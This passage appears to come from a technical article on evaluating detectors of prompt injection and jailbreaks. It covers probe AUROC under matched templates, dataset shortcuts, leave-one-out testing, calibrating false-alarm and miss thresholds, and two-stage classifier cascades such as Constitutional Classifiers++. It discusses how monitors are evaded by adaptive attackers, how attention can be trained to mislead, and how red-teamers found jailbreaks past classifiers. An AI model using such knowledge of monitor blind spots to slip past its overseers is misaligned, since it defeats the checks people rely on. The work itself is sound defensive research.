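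For screenshots, the researchers used matched templates that kept a malicious banner's position, size, colour and font and changed only its content. The table shows how well the probe separated malicious banners from each alternative.

| Compared with the malicious banner | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No banner | 0.998 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.489 |

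The probe could detect whether a banner contained text but could not distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish. The third row suggests that it may be somewhat sensitive to content. However, the gibberish kept the punctuation and capitalisation of the malicious banners, so the probe may have responded to typographical style. The test had only 20 banners of each kind, and the 95% interval for the last row runs from 0.33 to 0.65.

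Gupta and Tembey also put their harmless prompts in the same template as the attacks, which prevents a detector from succeeding just by recognizing the format. Their harmless texts were not rewritten versions of the attacks, so other differences could still have affected the scores. If every injection comes at the end of the data, some harmless prompts should also have an extra sentence there to control for position. Randomizing the model's weights provides a further check.

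Matched templates cannot show whether a detector has learned to recognise the datasets. Researchers often combine attacks from some collections with harmless texts from others, such as old company emails. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets in this way and found that a classifier could identify a text's source from a model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector could often label a text correctly by recognising its source.

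Ordinary cross-validation can overstate how well a monitor will do on new data. A better test is to train on all but one dataset and test on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the AUROC of Fomin's probe from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. Large differences between models on individual datasets are also not visible in the average. On one dataset of injected tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

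Switching off 14 features that Fomin had identified as dataset shortcuts hardly changed the AUROC, apparently because other features carried the same information. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop comes from reliance on dataset shortcuts and how much from unfamiliar attacks. Either way, the lower figure is a better estimate of performance on new traffic. These probes read hidden states, but attention scores can fail in a similar way, as Attention Tracker did on agent traces.

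A text-only baseline tests whether looking inside the model is worthwhile. Gao compared probes with classifiers that used only the visible text. Adding the probe to the text classifier raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 37.8% to 64.2% at the 5% threshold. When the task was to predict whether an agent would obey an injection, the text classifier and the probe each caught 2 of 38 cases, and the two combined caught 1.

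A monitor has to be compared with a strong baseline. When Fomin asked a language model to judge prompts, its detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93% depending on the wording of the request, and its false alarms ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The probe still caught more injections than the best usable wording at 3.5% false alarms (68% against 46%). Comparing the probe with a poor wording would have made its advantage look much larger.

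### What would justify a threshold

An operator should choose the threshold on labelled examples that played no part in building the detector. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way of doing this called risk control, which turns a limit on the error rate into a threshold. Let n be the number of safe outputs in the calibration set, and k(τ) the number that would set off an alarm at any point if the threshold were τ. For a maximum false-alarm rate ε, the operator takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

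(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next, unseen output.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, although an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too low. A stricter version guarantees the limit with a chosen confidence but needs more data. To guarantee a rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, Gao calculates that the operator needs at least

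n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

independent safe cases. At 95% confidence, this is 59 cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, so no finite threshold qualified, even for a limit of 10%.

Each calibration case has to match the unit on which the operator counts false alarms. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 40% of harmless tasks will set off an alarm, assuming the checks are independent. Calibration on single checks would show only the 5% rate. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem within a single output by counting an alarm at any step as an alarm on the whole output.

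A monitor can meet a limit on false alarms without catching any attacks, simply by never raising an alarm. Calibrating a monitor to meet the limit also cannot add information that its signal lacks. Schirmer and colleagues compared two signals for detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, a separate verifier model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half.

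An operator who treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety needs a limit on misses instead. The same method can provide one if the operator calibrates it on unsafe cases and chooses the highest threshold that misses few enough of them. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. Under Gao's formula, an operator also needs at least 299 independent attacks to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Variants of one template would not count as independent.

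All these guarantees assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. Gao found that this assumption can fail even when no attacker is adapting to the monitor. On new tasks in the same agent benchmark, two monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, although their thresholds were meant to keep the rate below 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a rate as high as 18.7%. The false alarm rate can also be much higher for some kinds of cases than it is overall. At the 5% threshold, a text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of all safe cases but 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace messaging service.

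The assumption is much harder to defend for misses than for false alarms. Harmless users do not choose their inputs to upset the calibration, and an operator can keep collecting new examples of ordinary traffic. Attackers look for inputs that get past the monitor, and Jia and colleagues found Attention Tracker largely ineffective against attackers who adapt to it. A model's attention can also be misleading because of how the model was trained. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can train models to give little attention to inputs the models still rely on.

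A threshold is justified only for the model, type of traffic and unit of counting it was calibrated for, so the operator should recalibrate it when any of these changes. Before relying on the threshold, the operator should also check its error rates on traffic collected after calibration, separately for each tool and kind of attack.

### Escalating an alarm and trusting silence

The consequences of a missed attack depend on what happens to inputs that raise no alarm. Suppose the operator also has a language-model judge that detects 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, and that its errors are unrelated to the monitor's. The table shows the results for a million inputs, 100 of them attacks, with monitors that detect 90% or 30% of attacks.

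| Arrangement | Inputs the judge reads | Missed attacks, 90% monitor | Missed attacks, 30% monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 | 9,999 |
| Judge reads everything, and either alarm counts | 1,000,000 | 2 | 14 | 19,898 |
| Judge reads only what the monitor flags | About 10,000 | 28 | 76 | 100 |

In the second row, the monitor is an additional alarm. Even the weak version catches attacks that the judge misses, but it also adds false alarms. The benefit shrinks if both miss the same attacks. In the third row, only inputs that the monitor flags get a stronger check, and the rest are cleared for good. This arrangement would let through more attacks than a judge that reads every input, and almost four times as many with the weak monitor.

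The third row looks much better to an operator who can't have the judge read every input. Without a check, all 100 attacks would get through. With the monitor as a first filter, the judge reads about 1% of the inputs, between 28 and 76 attacks get through, and false alarms fall to about 100. An imperfect filter is useful here because it directs the judge's limited checks to the inputs most likely to need them.

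The filter's threshold can also be much lower than that of a monitor that blocks inputs, because a false alarm only leads to another check. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 system for detecting objects in images rejected most negative examples with a first layer that needed little computation.

The best evidence for this design comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers first used a single large classifier to check every conversation. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The smaller classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software,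 this reduced the computation by a factor of 5.4.

People paid to find jailbreaks found five serious ones in 569,000 queries to the two-stage system and two in 226,000 queries to the single classifier. Both rates are about nine per million queries. But so few jailbreaks were found that the comparison cannot rule out a moderate loss of protection, especially since the rewards and test questions also changed between the two tests. Experts outside the reward programme found jailbreaks that worked across the test questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

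The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's computation, because it had to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a linear probe on the guarded model's hidden states, and combined another probe with the external classifier in the second stage. The final system used less than a fortieth of the computation of the original large classifier and flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

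The 0.05% shows that the system rarely disturbs users, but it doesn't measure misses. The evidence on misses comes from people's attempts to get past the complete system, including its first stage. Spot checks of unflagged traffic are a poor substitute for such tests. If a reviewer examined 1,000 unflagged inputs and found no attacks, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is 30 times the share of attacks in the example's unfiltered traffic. Ruling out a share above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 reviews with no attacks found.
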